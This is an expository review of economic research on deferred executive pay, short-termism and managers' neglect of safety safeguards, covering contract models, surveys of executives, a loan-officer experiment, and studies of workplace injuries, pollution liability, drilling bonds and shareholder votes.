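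This works reliably when managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of their pay, so owners who want more care have to make the pay depend on later evidence. Contracts that call for more care therefore pay later, so a moderate minimum wait mainly affects contracts that call for less care.

When managers have poor alternatives, owners can also get more care by raising the bonus without changing the payment date. Lengthening the wait slightly beyond what owners would choose may then increase care, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how quickly failures reveal the difference between levels of care.

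In one simple case, the bank's failure rate stays constant over time and managers have poor alternatives. The owners then prefer to wait 1/r years before paying the bonus, regardless of how much care they want, so they would wait five years if r is 20%. A compulsory wait of seven years raises the cost of the bonus by about 7%, and a wait of ten years raises it by about 36%. These percentages are the same for every level of care, but greater care requires a larger bonus, so the longer wait adds more dollars to the cost of greater care and the owners respond by paying for less of it.

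In every version of the model, as the compulsory wait grows, the cost of deferring large bonuses eventually outweighs any advantage from later evidence, and in the limit the owners ask for no care at all. Long compulsory waits therefore look risky as regulation, even where owners might choose them voluntarily. The size of the risk is uncertain because it depends on how impatient managers are and how failures arrive, both of which a regulator would find hard to measure.

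Clawing back bonuses adds nothing in this model, because owners already make deferred bonuses depend on the bank's survival. When the required deferral is long and managers have good alternatives, owners replace part of the bonus with salary, which the rules don't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues find that extending clawback to salaries would prevent this, because owners could then comply only by asking managers to take enough care.

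James Spindler, a law professor at the University of Texas, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. *Hidden Costs of Mandatory Long-Term Compensation* (Spindler, 2012) describes an executive who could earn $10 a year elsewhere and will work honestly only if poor results cost $4. A company can pay a $6 salary and a $4 bonus for success. It can also pay an $8 salary, add $2 for success, and deduct $2 if the success later proves false. An executive who fakes the first year's results gets $10 in the first year and $6 in the second under either scheme, so the clawback only relabels the payments. If the company instead pays a $9 salary and a $1 bonus subject to clawback, faking costs the executive only $2, and the executive will cheat.

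Hoffmann and colleagues therefore advise regulators to make bank owners put up more of their own capital before trying to regulate bonuses. Owners with more to lose would want more care and write suitable contracts themselves. Biais and colleagues think capital rules need to be combined with rules on managers' pay, since in their model the manager neglects risk even when the other party bears the whole loss. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because capital rules address harm to outsiders, while deferral addresses managers who know more than their employers. A bank with both problems probably needs both remedies, but deferral alone is a poor remedy for harm to outsiders.

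### Waiting longer than a career

The median tenure of a chief executive is about six years, so a bonus due after 16 years would reach a typical departing chief executive almost ten years after he or she left. In principle this is no obstacle if managers keep the right to the bonus after they leave, because the manager in *Only Time Will Tell* makes one choice at the start and does not have to stay. If leaving cancels the bonus, the manager has the same short horizon as in the first worked example.

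A manager's successors can also cause failures. If they add 5 percentage points to the yearly failure rate whatever the first manager did, a careful manager's chance of a clean record after 11 years falls from 80% to 46%. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so the contract still works for a manager who is indifferent to risk if the owner promises a larger sum. Most people dislike risk, however, and would want extra pay for a bonus that depended so heavily on other people's work.

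Spindler concludes that restricting when managers can sell their shares leaves incentives largely the same unless the restriction is long compared with the manager's tenure. Suppose a manager stays for five years and earns one share a year. If the manager can sell each share immediately, five shares remain to be sold in the first year, including those not yet earned, and only one in the last. With a three-year restriction, the manager still has four to sell in the last year.

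The example seems to support a weaker claim, since a fourfold increase in the final year, when managers otherwise have least at stake, is substantial. For delayed failures, however, the objection is stronger than Spindler makes it. The manager sells the last share in year eight, so a failure that appears in year 16 costs that manager nothing unless investors anticipated it before the sale.

Holding shares until after retirement, as some reformers propose, would cover more of the lag but expose managers to more luck. If a share price moves randomly, the spread of possible prices grows with the square root of time, so it is four times as wide after 16 years as after one. A nervous manager might then avoid useful risks as well as harmful ones. Spindler also describes managers who postpone good projects until closer to the date when they can sell, or who withhold uncertain news because they gain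 nothing by announcing it early. Withholding news would be particularly unhelpful for safeguards because it could lengthen the lag.

When Hoffmann and colleagues allow for managers who dislike risk, the best contract pays for a wider range of records and sets a higher standard for later payments. It still uses early evidence, which addresses another of Spindler's objections. He warns that judging managers only on long-term results can treat a good but unlucky manager like a bad one, even when an early share price would have been enough to tell them apart. His criticism is sound for a rule that excludes early results, but a late payment can depend on the whole record.

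### Promises that both sides want to break

Once the manager has done the work, deferral has served its purpose, and both sides would gain by ending it. In the example without a lag, the promised bonus costs the owner $260,000 but is worth only $150,000 to a careful manager, so replacing it with an immediate payment of $200,000 would make both better off.

A manager who expects this offer has no reason to take care. The deferred bonus would be worth $50,000 to a careless manager, but the owner cannot tell who was careless and would offer everyone the same $200,000. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the owner can commit to the original contract. Biais and colleagues assume the same, and the assumption matters even more in their model because the owner has to close profitable plants after repeated losses.

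A compulsory waiting period could therefore help owners whose promises are not believable. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that if a board cannot commit itself, a legal minimum may make careful work cheaper to obtain. Their warning about strict rules applies to owners who could already keep their word. A rule that lets owners choose the waiting period but bans them from paying before it ends would solve the commitment problem with less risk of backfiring.

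### What the manager and the company can lose

The contracts in these models cancel pay that the manager has not yet received. Clawback of money already paid is harder to enforce, partly because the manager may have spent it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore focus on cancelling unpaid bonuses, which they regard as the more relevant kind of clawback in practice.

The penalty only has to outweigh what the manager saves by being careless, however large the harm. In the power-line example, the manager saves $100,000, so a $150,000 bonus is enough whether the fire would destroy a shed or a town. The cap on penalties matters more when care is expensive for the manager or makes little difference to the failure rate. If careless work raises the annual failure rate by only 2 percentage points instead of 10, the best payment date without a lag moves from 11 years to 17, and the bonus costs the owner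 $812,000. An owner who cannot afford such a bonus has to spread payments over more dates and reward less informative records, as Inderst and Opp show. If the limit on payments is low enough, no contract will produce careful work.

A company might also go bankrupt before the payment date. If the failure itself bankrupts the company, the manager's incentive is unaffected, because the manager would have lost the bonus anyway. Bankruptcy from other causes is a bigger problem. If it has a 5% chance of happening each year and would wipe out the bonus, the company has to promise about 1.7 times as much for a bonus due in 11 years to be worth the same to the manager. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest keeping bonuses in an escrow account, separate from the company's other assets, so that the money survives a bankruptcy.

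Escrow protects the manager's incentive to invest in safeguards, but the owners have no reason to defer the manager's pay if limited liability makes a safeguard a bad purchase for them, as it did for the $150m company in the earlier example.

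## Surveys of managers and experiments with decision-makers

In Stein's model, managers protect this year's earnings by turning down investments they know are good. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives whether their companies would do this, and many said they would.

### What executives say they would cut

The researchers surveyed executives in late 2003, by email and at a conference in New York. They got answers from 401 companies, a response rate of about 10%, and interviewed 20 executives at length. The main results cover the 312 companies they could identify as publicly traded.

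In one survey question, executives imagined that their company might miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said it might change an accounting assumption, but the Enron and WorldCom scandals were recent, and executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting budgets than to adjusting the books.

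The question grouped maintenance with research and advertising, so the answers don't show how many executives would cut maintenance alone. Deferred maintenance came up in the interviews as a way to reach a target. Putting off an inspection for three months is usually harmless, but the danger comes from putting it off again the next quarter.

Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company with a 12% cost of capital. The project was as risky as the rest of the business and would lower the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

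| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Because the project is the same in every row, neither ordinary discounting nor disagreement about the risk can easily explain the drop from 80% to 59%. Stein's model doesn't fully explain it either, because its investors mark the company down by the same amount for every missing cent, whether or not it has reached a target. In the last row, the company is already 50 cents short and has no target left to protect, yet fewer executives would go ahead than Graham and colleagues had expected.

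The executives' reasons are closer to Stein's account. About 81% said that missing a target creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, and 60% said outsiders might suspect hidden problems. One finance chief compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more behind the walls. Investors expect a healthy company to find the last few cents of earnings it needs to meet a target, so they take a miss as a sign of trouble.

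Other answers fit the theory less well. Of the 46 private companies in the survey, 86% said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% said they might delay a project, though private companies should be less willing to do either if stock market pressure is the main cause. Companies with more insider ownership gave much the same answers as the rest. Companies with older chief executives were less likely to say they might delay a project (46%, compared with 59% of those with younger ones), even though older chief executives have less time left in the job and so, on the simplest view, shorter horizons.

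These comparisons are weak evidence because the groups are small and the age difference is only marginally significant. Private companies also have lenders, and their executives put a lot of weight on the terms of their loans. Young chief executives may care more about one bad quarter because they still have a reputation to build. Still, the answers are evidence against the view that share prices or approaching retirement explain most of the neglect.

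### What executives say they did

Barton, Bailey and Zoffer, in *Rising to the challenge of short-termism*, report a later survey in which senior executives and directors around the world were asked nearly the same question about a missed target. It received 384 responses in late 2015 and early 2016. Where long-term thinking was a major part of management culture, 45% of respondents said the company would probably cut discretionary spending and 33% that it would delay a project. At other companies the figures were 71% and 55%. The combined figures, about 62% and 47%, are somewhat lower than in 2003, but the samples are too different to show a trend. The respondents also judged their own company's culture, and those who described it as long-term were likely to answer the other questions to match.

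The same respondents blamed competition more than they blamed shareholders. Among those who felt growing pressure for quick results, 51% named tougher competition in their industry as a main reason, and 14% named activist investors. The survey would not distinguish a manager who cuts maintenance because a rival has cut prices from one who cuts it to please the stock market.

All these questions are about hypothetical situations. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025) recruited nearly a thousand executives from companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American listed companies, and asked about real conduct. Of those who answered directly, 18% said their company had changed its operations between 2018 and 2023 to meet a near-term target at the expense of long-term value.

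Other executives took part in a list experiment (Gies Business, 2025). In this method, each executive reports how many statements on a list are true, without saying which. Only one group's list includes the sensitive statement, so the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of executives who would call it true. With this method, the figure rose from 18% to about 30%. The estimate for accounting fraud was 12%, although nobody had admitted to fraud when asked directly. The 30% is rough because the method needs many responses to be precise.

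The best comparison from the 2003 survey is probably the 55% of respondents who said they might delay a project even if doing so sacrificed some value, since the 80% who said they might cut spending did not have to admit any loss of value. By that measure, stated willingness was about twice as common as the conduct that Cade and colleagues estimate, even though their estimate covers six years. Managers at some companies may never have come close enough to a target to be tempted.

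The surveys also don't measure how much value the cuts destroyed. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) notes that well-identified evidence of large long-term losses is still limited. It proposes that managers sometimes accept a real cost to influence investors who can't tell a temporary setback from a lasting decline. A cut made for this reason might be worthwhile for shareholders, but if it falls on inspections, the equipment still goes unchecked.

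### Loan officers and a three-month wait

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested how pay affects lending decisions. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, to assess real applications for small-business loans that a large lender had already processed. Each session had six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one from an applicant the lender had turned down.

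The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for the session. The table shows the payment in rupees for each decision. The typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time.

| Scheme | Approves, borrower repays | Approves, borrower defaults | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An officer who cared only about money would approve a loan if the chance of repayment was above one-half under the baseline scheme, or above two-thirds under the high-powered scheme. Under the origination bonus, the same officer would approve every loan without reviewing it. The bonus raised approvals by only about 8 percentage points, from 71%, so officers evidently cared about something besides the payment. The high-powered scheme made them 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that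 had gone bad, though only the larger estimate is statistically significant. It also raised the lender's profit by roughly $150 to $175 per approved loan.

In some sessions, officers received 108 rupees, paid 3 for each extra section of a file they wanted to read, and kept the rest. Reading a section is a small safeguard, since it costs money now and lowers the chance of a later loss. In some of these sessions, the researchers also delayed the officers' earnings by three months. The next table shows the change in sections read per file from the baseline scheme with immediate payment, under which officers read about four on average.

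| Scheme | Paid at once | Paid after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −0.21 |
| High-powered | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Origination bonus | −0.17 | −0.08 |

Delaying payment eliminated the benefit of high-powered pay. In a stricter comparison that accounts for differences between officers and between files, high-powered pay produced a gain of 0.25 sections when it was immediate and almost none when it was delayed. The lender's profits also appeared lower when high-powered pay was delayed, but profits varied too much for this to be certain. Delay may have made the origination bonus less harmful, which would make sense if delay weakens bad incentives as well as good ones.

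The experiment tests only half of the theory of deferred pay, so this result is weaker evidence against deferral than it looks. In the models, an owner delays pay because failures gradually reveal careless work. Here the researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted, so they learned nothing by waiting three more months. The experiment therefore included the drawback of deferral, that officers had to wait for their pay, but not the benefit of better information about their work.

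The officers behaved as if a three-month wait took away most of a payment's value, which is still a problem for the theory. Even someone who discounts at 20% a year should value a payment three months away at about 95% of an immediate one. If managers were as impatient as the officers with large bonuses, owners could hardly afford to defer them. In the earlier power-line example, raising the gap between the manager's discount rate and the owner's from 5 to 50 percentage points would shorten the best deferral from 11 years to under two and raise the cost of the bonus from $260,000 to about $1.5m.

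Real managers are probably less impatient than this. The sums were about an hour and a half's wages, and people tend to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. Some officers may have been short of cash, or may have doubted that they would still be with the bank in three months. The experiment is good evidence that delay weakens incentives, but a poor guide to how much delay would weaken the incentive from a bonus worth several years' salary.

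Cole and colleagues also tried something close to a clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, and those on the high-powered scheme could lose this money on bad loans. Officers on that scheme who received the money read slightly more of each file than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the lender's profits barely changed.

Pay affected the officers' judgement as well as their effort. Their risk ratings had no bearing on their pay, but they rated applicants as safer under the origination bonus. They may have read applications less carefully, wanted to justify an approval, or convinced themselves that the applicants were safer. Honest disagreement about risk is therefore hard to recognise in a real company, because a manager's sincere opinion may depend on the bonus.

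Officers near retirement read about 10% less of each file than 30-year-olds. This is consistent with a short horizon, but experienced officers may also need to read less. The amount officers read differed more between individuals than between pay schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort read about 45% more than one at the 25th, while moving from baseline to high-powered pay increased reading by 23%.

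### When nothing goes wrong

People also neglect protection when they bear every loss themselves, so pay cannot be the only explanation. One possibility is that people learn from experience to see inspections as unnecessary if skipping them usually has no consequences.

In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev studied this kind of learning by having participants choose repeatedly between options whose odds they could learn only from the results. According to *Description- versus experience-based choice*, participants typically played 400 rounds, each with feedback and a small amount of money at stake. In four of ten comparisons, their choices differed significantly from those of people who had read a description of the odds. The people who learned from experience gave too little weight to rare outcomes.

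Later experiments suggest that protection does decay. Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that people who read about a rare outcome are at first too sensitive to it. With feedback, most of them come to act as if they believed "it won't happen to me".

A likely reason is that people rely on a small part of their experience. Suppose protection costs $1 a round and prevents a $30 loss that has a 5% chance of striking each round. It prevents an average loss of $1.50 a round, so it is always worth buying. Now suppose someone buys it only if it would have paid for itself over the last ten rounds. The chance that no loss struck in those rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so they skip protection 60% of the time. Someone who looked back over 50 rounds would skip it about 28% of the time, because protection would have paid for itself only if at least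 two losses had struck.

Homeowners behave similarly outside the laboratory. They often buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it after a few years without one, though some cancel for reasons unrelated to learning, such as selling their home.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to companies. A participant playing 400 rounds for small sums has only the results to learn from, whereas a utility has engineers who can calculate a failure rate. But a manager may read the engineers' report and then see no failures for 15 years. On Erev's account, that experience tends to influence the manager more than the report does.

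### Lucky escapes

A near miss should help because it reveals a danger before it causes harm, which in effect shortens the lag. For example, a crew that finds a hook worn almost through learns of the danger before it causes a fire.

But a near miss helps only if people treat it as a warning. Suppose two supervisors skip the same inspection, and a hook breaks on each of their lines. One line falls on dry grass and starts a fire, while the other falls on wet ground and does no damage. The supervisors were equally careless, but a board that judges by results will blame the first and may see nothing wrong with the second. The second supervisor may also conclude that a broken hook is less dangerous than the engineers said.

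In the contract models, owners use any evidence that separates careful managers from careless ones, so the models leave out the mistake of treating a lucky escape as a success. A board that makes this mistake ignores such evidence and may promote the manager responsible for the close call, which weakens managers' incentive to invest in safeguards.

### Telling pay from experience

Company records alone may not show whether managers neglect safeguards because they can leave before a failure or because everyone sees years in which skipping the safeguards appears to work. Both explanations predict more neglect when failures take longer to occur.

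The survey question about the 16% project supports the incentive explanation over the learning one, because executives were told the return and the risk, and those who would turn the project down knew what they were giving up. The loan experiment separates the two explanations better. Random assignment changed the officers' pay but not their experience, and their accuracy did not improve from session to session, so learning cannot explain the effect of the three-month wait. Incentives do not account for Barron and Erev's results, because their participants neglected rare outcomes with no employer and no delay in their pay.

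Each cause can therefore work without the other, but none of these experiments measures which matters more for a safeguard against a failure decades away. One in six of the loans had ended in default, a rate very different from the failure rate of a power line, and most of the lender's defaults appeared within five months.

If managers underinvest in safeguards because they judge risk from experience, an accident at another company should raise spending even if pay hasn't changed, and the effect should fade over years without accidents. If they underinvest because of their pay incentives, spending should shift when a bonus scheme or retirement date changes, even without an accident.

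## Company records: earnings targets, share vesting, liability and bonds

In the 2003 survey by Graham and colleagues, about 80% of finance executives said their company might cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target. If some of those cuts reduce safety spending, more workers would probably be injured in years when companies are struggling to meet a target.

Safety budgets can be large enough to tempt a manager to cut them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) cites Patterson-UTI, an American drilling company, which estimated that it spent the equivalent of 7% of its total income on worker safety between 2001 and 2010. Missing an earnings target can also sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings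 Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*.

### Injuries when companies just meet a forecast

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by a very small margin with companies that missed their forecasts and companies that beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group are more likely than others to have done something unusual to reach their forecasts.

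The injury figures came from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and covered 2002 to 2011. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports that the sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that had only just met a forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company only just met its forecast.

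The companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries. They should have had the most if a rush of orders was raising earnings and injuries together, without anyone neglecting safety.

Caskey and Ozel also found signs of what caused the extra injuries. Among companies that had narrowly met a forecast, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far and where each employee was producing more. Employees can produce more by working faster, which leaves less time for precautions, or by working longer hours, which leaves less time for rest. The evidence on spending is indirect because the researchers had to infer safety spending from general overheads, where a cut in training looks the same as a cut in travel.

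The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injury claims do more to raise a company's insurance premiums, and among companies that do a lot of business with governments, which often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. In each setting, an injury costs the company more or costs it sooner, so managers do seem to respond to those costs. However, the pattern does not show whether managers underinvest in safety because the costs come later or because they fall on others, since workers bear much of the harm from an injury whenever it happens.

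These injury records are a better test of pressure to meet a target than of a long delay, because a tired worker who skips a precaution may get hurt the same day. Some of the company's own costs do come later, for example when it struggles to recruit or has to offer higher wages. But if managers let injuries rise in the same year as the cuts, they are unlikely to take more care to prevent a failure 20 years away.

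### Why more analysts can mean fewer injuries

Bradley and colleagues found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, although the opposite might be expected if analysts' forecasts put workers at risk. They used the same OSHA data, with 31,336 yearly records from 1,856 companies. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage was associated with a 16% lower injury rate. That figure comes from their simplest comparison, which does not account for lasting differences between industries or companies. With different controls, the estimated effect varied about fourfold but always had the same sign.

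Safer companies might attract more analysts. To address this, Bradley and colleagues used eight closures and eight mergers of brokerage firms, which made analysts drop companies for reasons unrelated to the companies. Injury rates then rose at the affected workplaces, to about 33% above the rate at similar workplaces whose companies had kept their analysts. The direction is believable, but the size is hard to accept, because a closure or merger would usually remove one analyst from a company, yet the estimated effect is twice that of moving across the middle half of the range of analyst coverage.

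Analysts might reduce injuries by asking about them. Managers or analysts discussed workplace safety in 2,273 of the 24,971 earnings calls the researchers searched, and the subject came up more often at companies covered by more analysts. Those companies were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety, though only about 5% of the companies' yearly pay records included such a condition. In the journal version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, the link between coverage and injuries is stronger at companies with weak internal governance, where outside scrutiny should matter most.

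The two findings are compatible. When Bradley and colleagues added a marker for companies that had barely met a forecast, those companies still had more injuries, and companies with more analysts still had fewer. A company with 20 analysts may be safer than one with two and still have its worst year for injuries when it barely meets its forecast. In terms of Stein's model, analysts let investors see more of what a manager does, while a forecast gives the manager a reason to cut whatever investors still cannot see.

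Bradley and colleagues also cite evidence that injury rates fell significantly after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. This is consistent with quarterly targets causing injuries, but new owners usually change many other things about a company too.

### When executives are about to sell

A company can hit its forecast by luck, so hitting it is a noisy sign of pressure. The date when an executive's shares *vest*, or become free to sell, is easier to interpret. Companies often pay executives in shares that vest only after a set period, commonly a few years. In Stein's model, managers borrow more from next year's earnings when they are about to sell a larger part of their shares.

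In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that investment, including research spending, grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Companies were also more likely to beat their earnings forecasts by a narrow margin in those quarters, the same sign of strain that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries.

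Boards usually fix vesting dates years in advance, so a sudden shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the timing. Ordinary discounting and honest disagreement about risk don't explain it well either, because neither should change from quarter to quarter with the executive's vesting schedule. The finding is therefore some of the best evidence that a manager's time horizon affects spending.

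The study is weaker evidence about safeguards. Some of the missing investment may have been wasteful, in which case the owners lost little. Research spending also has its own line in the accounts, so investors can see when it falls. Managers who cut spending that investors can see would probably cut inspections at least as readily, but the study did not measure inspections.

### A court ruling that protected parent companies

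Vesting dates affect when an executive can sell shares. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling changed who would have to pay for pollution found in the ground years later.

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 to make companies clean up toxic sites, including those that had closed long before. A typical cleanup costs $43m. Love Canal, the dump that prompted the law, took 21 years and $400m to clean. If a subsidiary went bankrupt, federal courts in some parts of the country would make its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere used a much narrower test. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that, a parent generally had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form or run the polluting plant itself.

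Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. About half the plants were in regions where parents gained new protection, and the rest were in regions where the law hardly changed. Akey and Appel could compare plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different regions.

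In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also became about 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment or processes to prevent pollution. Production and employment barely changed, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their pollution did not rise.

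These results are mainly evidence about limited liability, because the ruling reduced the parent's share of cleanup costs without changing how long the chemicals would take to cause harm. The response was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, which were the most likely to leave a cleanup to others.

The ruling affected who would pay for cleanups in the distant future, and managers apparently changed their behaviour in response. They would have had little reason to do so if they had ignored every cost beyond the next two or three years. Investors seem to have cared too. Shares in the most exposed parent companies gained roughly 1% relative to others around the date of the Supreme Court hearing, though there was no similar gain when the court announced its decision. Companies may still give distant costs too little weight, even if they don't ignore them.

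The pollution estimate depends heavily on how Akey and Appel handled zeros. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to the number of pounds before taking logs. On that scale, a plant's rise from zero pounds to one counts about seven times as much as a rise from 1,000 pounds to 1,100. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, cite work showing that this method can give an effect the wrong sign.

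Many economists now prefer Poisson regression for data of this kind. In the simplest version of Akey and Appel's comparison, it gives a fall in pollution of about 5% instead of a rise. The margin of error runs from a fall of 27% to a rise of 25%, so this result leaves the original finding in doubt but doesn't show that pollution fell. However, Capponi and Qu show that Poisson regression can perform badly when data contain many zeros and the remaining values are very unevenly spread.

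The drop in prevention is more convincing. Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had taken a preventive step, so they did not need logarithms. Prevention is also more relevant to this question because it is itself a safeguard. The main worry is that the newly protected plants had been doing more of it before the ruling. Akey and Appel suggest that the threat of liability had encouraged them, which is plausible, but some of the later drop could be a return to normal.

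### Bonds for Texas drillers

If companies neglect safeguards because bankruptcy protects them, making them insure against the damage they could not pay for should reduce the neglect. Texas tried this in 2001, when it began requiring oil and gas companies to post bonds. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the company cannot, and charges the company a premium.

The earlier company with only $150m to lose refused a $10m safeguard that would make a $400m loss 5 percentage points less likely, because it counted only $7.5m of the $20m expected saving. Suppose it had to insure the other $250m. Ignoring interest, an insurer who charges a fair price for the whole risk at the start would take 0.05 × $250m, or $12.5m, off the premium if the company bought the safeguard. Together with the $7.5m, this would give the company the full $20m.

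The discount also arrives immediately, so even a manager who expects to leave next year would spend $10m to save $12.5m on this year's premium, however long the failure takes to appear. A bond can therefore correct for a short horizon as well as for limited liability, provided the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small and large Texas drillers before and after the rule. Small companies were the most able to escape liability through bankruptcy, so the rule should have changed their behaviour the most. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the rule than in the two years before, while large drillers'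 record did not change meaningfully.

Better practice was only part of the reason. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of their production went to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost drilling, which Boomhower argues may have done more harm than good, stopped altogether. A drawback of the policy is that a bond can also force out a careful small company that cannot raise the money.

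The comparison is valid only if nothing else affected small drillers differently at the same time. A change in oil prices, for example, might have pushed out the weakest companies even without the rule, but it would less easily explain why the companies that left were those with the worst environmental records.

Boomhower's results also fit limited liability better than short managerial horizons. Large drillers employ professional managers with bonuses and careers to think about, and their record did not change. Many small drillers are probably run by their owners, who might expect to stay for decades. If short horizons explained the lack of care, we would expect the large companies to have worse records than the small ones, but their records were better.

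A bond also covers only a fixed sum, and an operator can delay the cost of closing a well by leaving it idle. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that taxpayers are increasingly responsible for the state's growing problem with old wells. Texas lawmakers have passed a bill that requires operators to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years, with enforcement due to start in September 2027.

### Close votes on long-term pay

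Unlike these rules, some shareholder votes changed how long managers had to wait for their pay. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, used these votes to test whether longer horizons help a company. They collected 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked American companies to use more long-term pay, such as shares that executives cannot sell for some years.

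A company whose shareholders want long-term pay may differ in many ways from one whose shareholders do not. The researchers therefore compared companies where proposals for long-term pay barely passed with companies where they barely failed. In 2005, for instance, a proposal at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, passed with 50.1% of the vote. Whether such a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% is largely luck, so the two groups should be otherwise alike.

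On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed returned 1.14 percentage points more than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. For the median company in the sample, worth about $14bn, that is a gain of roughly $160m. Profits at the companies where a proposal passed dipped slightly in the following year and then rose. These companies also spent more on research and scored better on an outside index of how they treated employees and the environment.

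The votes were not binding, so the figure measures the effect of approving long-term pay, not adopting it. If boards followed only some of the votes, the effect of adoption would be larger. Flammer and Bansal found that long-term pay increased afterwards. They warn against extending the results to companies without activist shareholders.

The small number of close votes is a bigger concern. Only 65 proposals finished within five percentage points of the threshold, and share returns on the day of a vote had a standard deviation of 2.2%. If those votes were split evenly, a simple comparison of averages would have a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so a difference of 1.14 points is about twice what chance would typically produce. Flammer and Bansal get a more precise estimate by fitting curves to all 808 votes, but it depends partly on the shape of the curves.

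The better scores for employees and the environment are this study's closest measure of safeguards. But after a proposal passed, companies also produced more patents that were either great successes or complete failures, so longer-term pay seems to have encouraged executives to take bigger risks. Bigger risks are often good for research but may be bad for a power line or a chemical plant, particularly if the long-term pay consists of options, which gain value when a share price swings more widely. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution after the Supreme Court ruling came from companies whose executives had the most to gain from such swings. A board that wants more safeguards therefore has to consider what the pay rewards, as well as how long executives wait for it.

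### When deferral is compulsory

Bank regulators went further than shareholders and required deferred pay by law. In the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, such a rule could make bankers either more or less careful. Britain's rules after the financial crisis offer one of the better tests. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna compared British banks with companies that the rules did not cover. They found that the banks became less of a threat to the wider financial system, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily.

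The first result is encouraging, but other reforms could explain it. Regulators tightened the rules on banks' capital and supervision in the same years, and a bank with more capital is safer whatever it pays its managers. The departures are also a concern, because a rule that makes chief executives leave sooner might undo some of its own effect if they lose their deferred pay when they leave.

### The case against general short-termism

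Some scholars think concern about companies' short-term focus is exaggerated. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have made the same complaint since about 1980. If they had been right, decades of poor investment should have reduced American companies' profits by then, but profits were close to record levels. Share prices were also high relative to earnings, which is hard to explain if companies had been sacrificing future earnings. And if listed companies had been turning down good long-term projects, private equity and venture capital funds should have made exceptional returns by taking them up, but Kaplan finds that, on the whole, they had not.

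Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' spending on research has risen over the long run, and investors have put very high values on technology companies whose profits were still years away. Roe also thinks people often blame short-termism for problems with other causes. A company that pollutes because the harm falls on its neighbours would still do so if its managers planned for the long term.

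Kaplan and Roe are persuasive about investments that investors can see and value, and several of the studies above support them. Share prices rose on the day shareholders voted for long-term pay, and investors seem to have noticed when a court reduced a cleanup bill that might be decades away. The findings on vesting don't seriously weaken Kaplan and Roe's argument either, because a chief executive can delay spending by a quarter or two without doing much damage to the economy.

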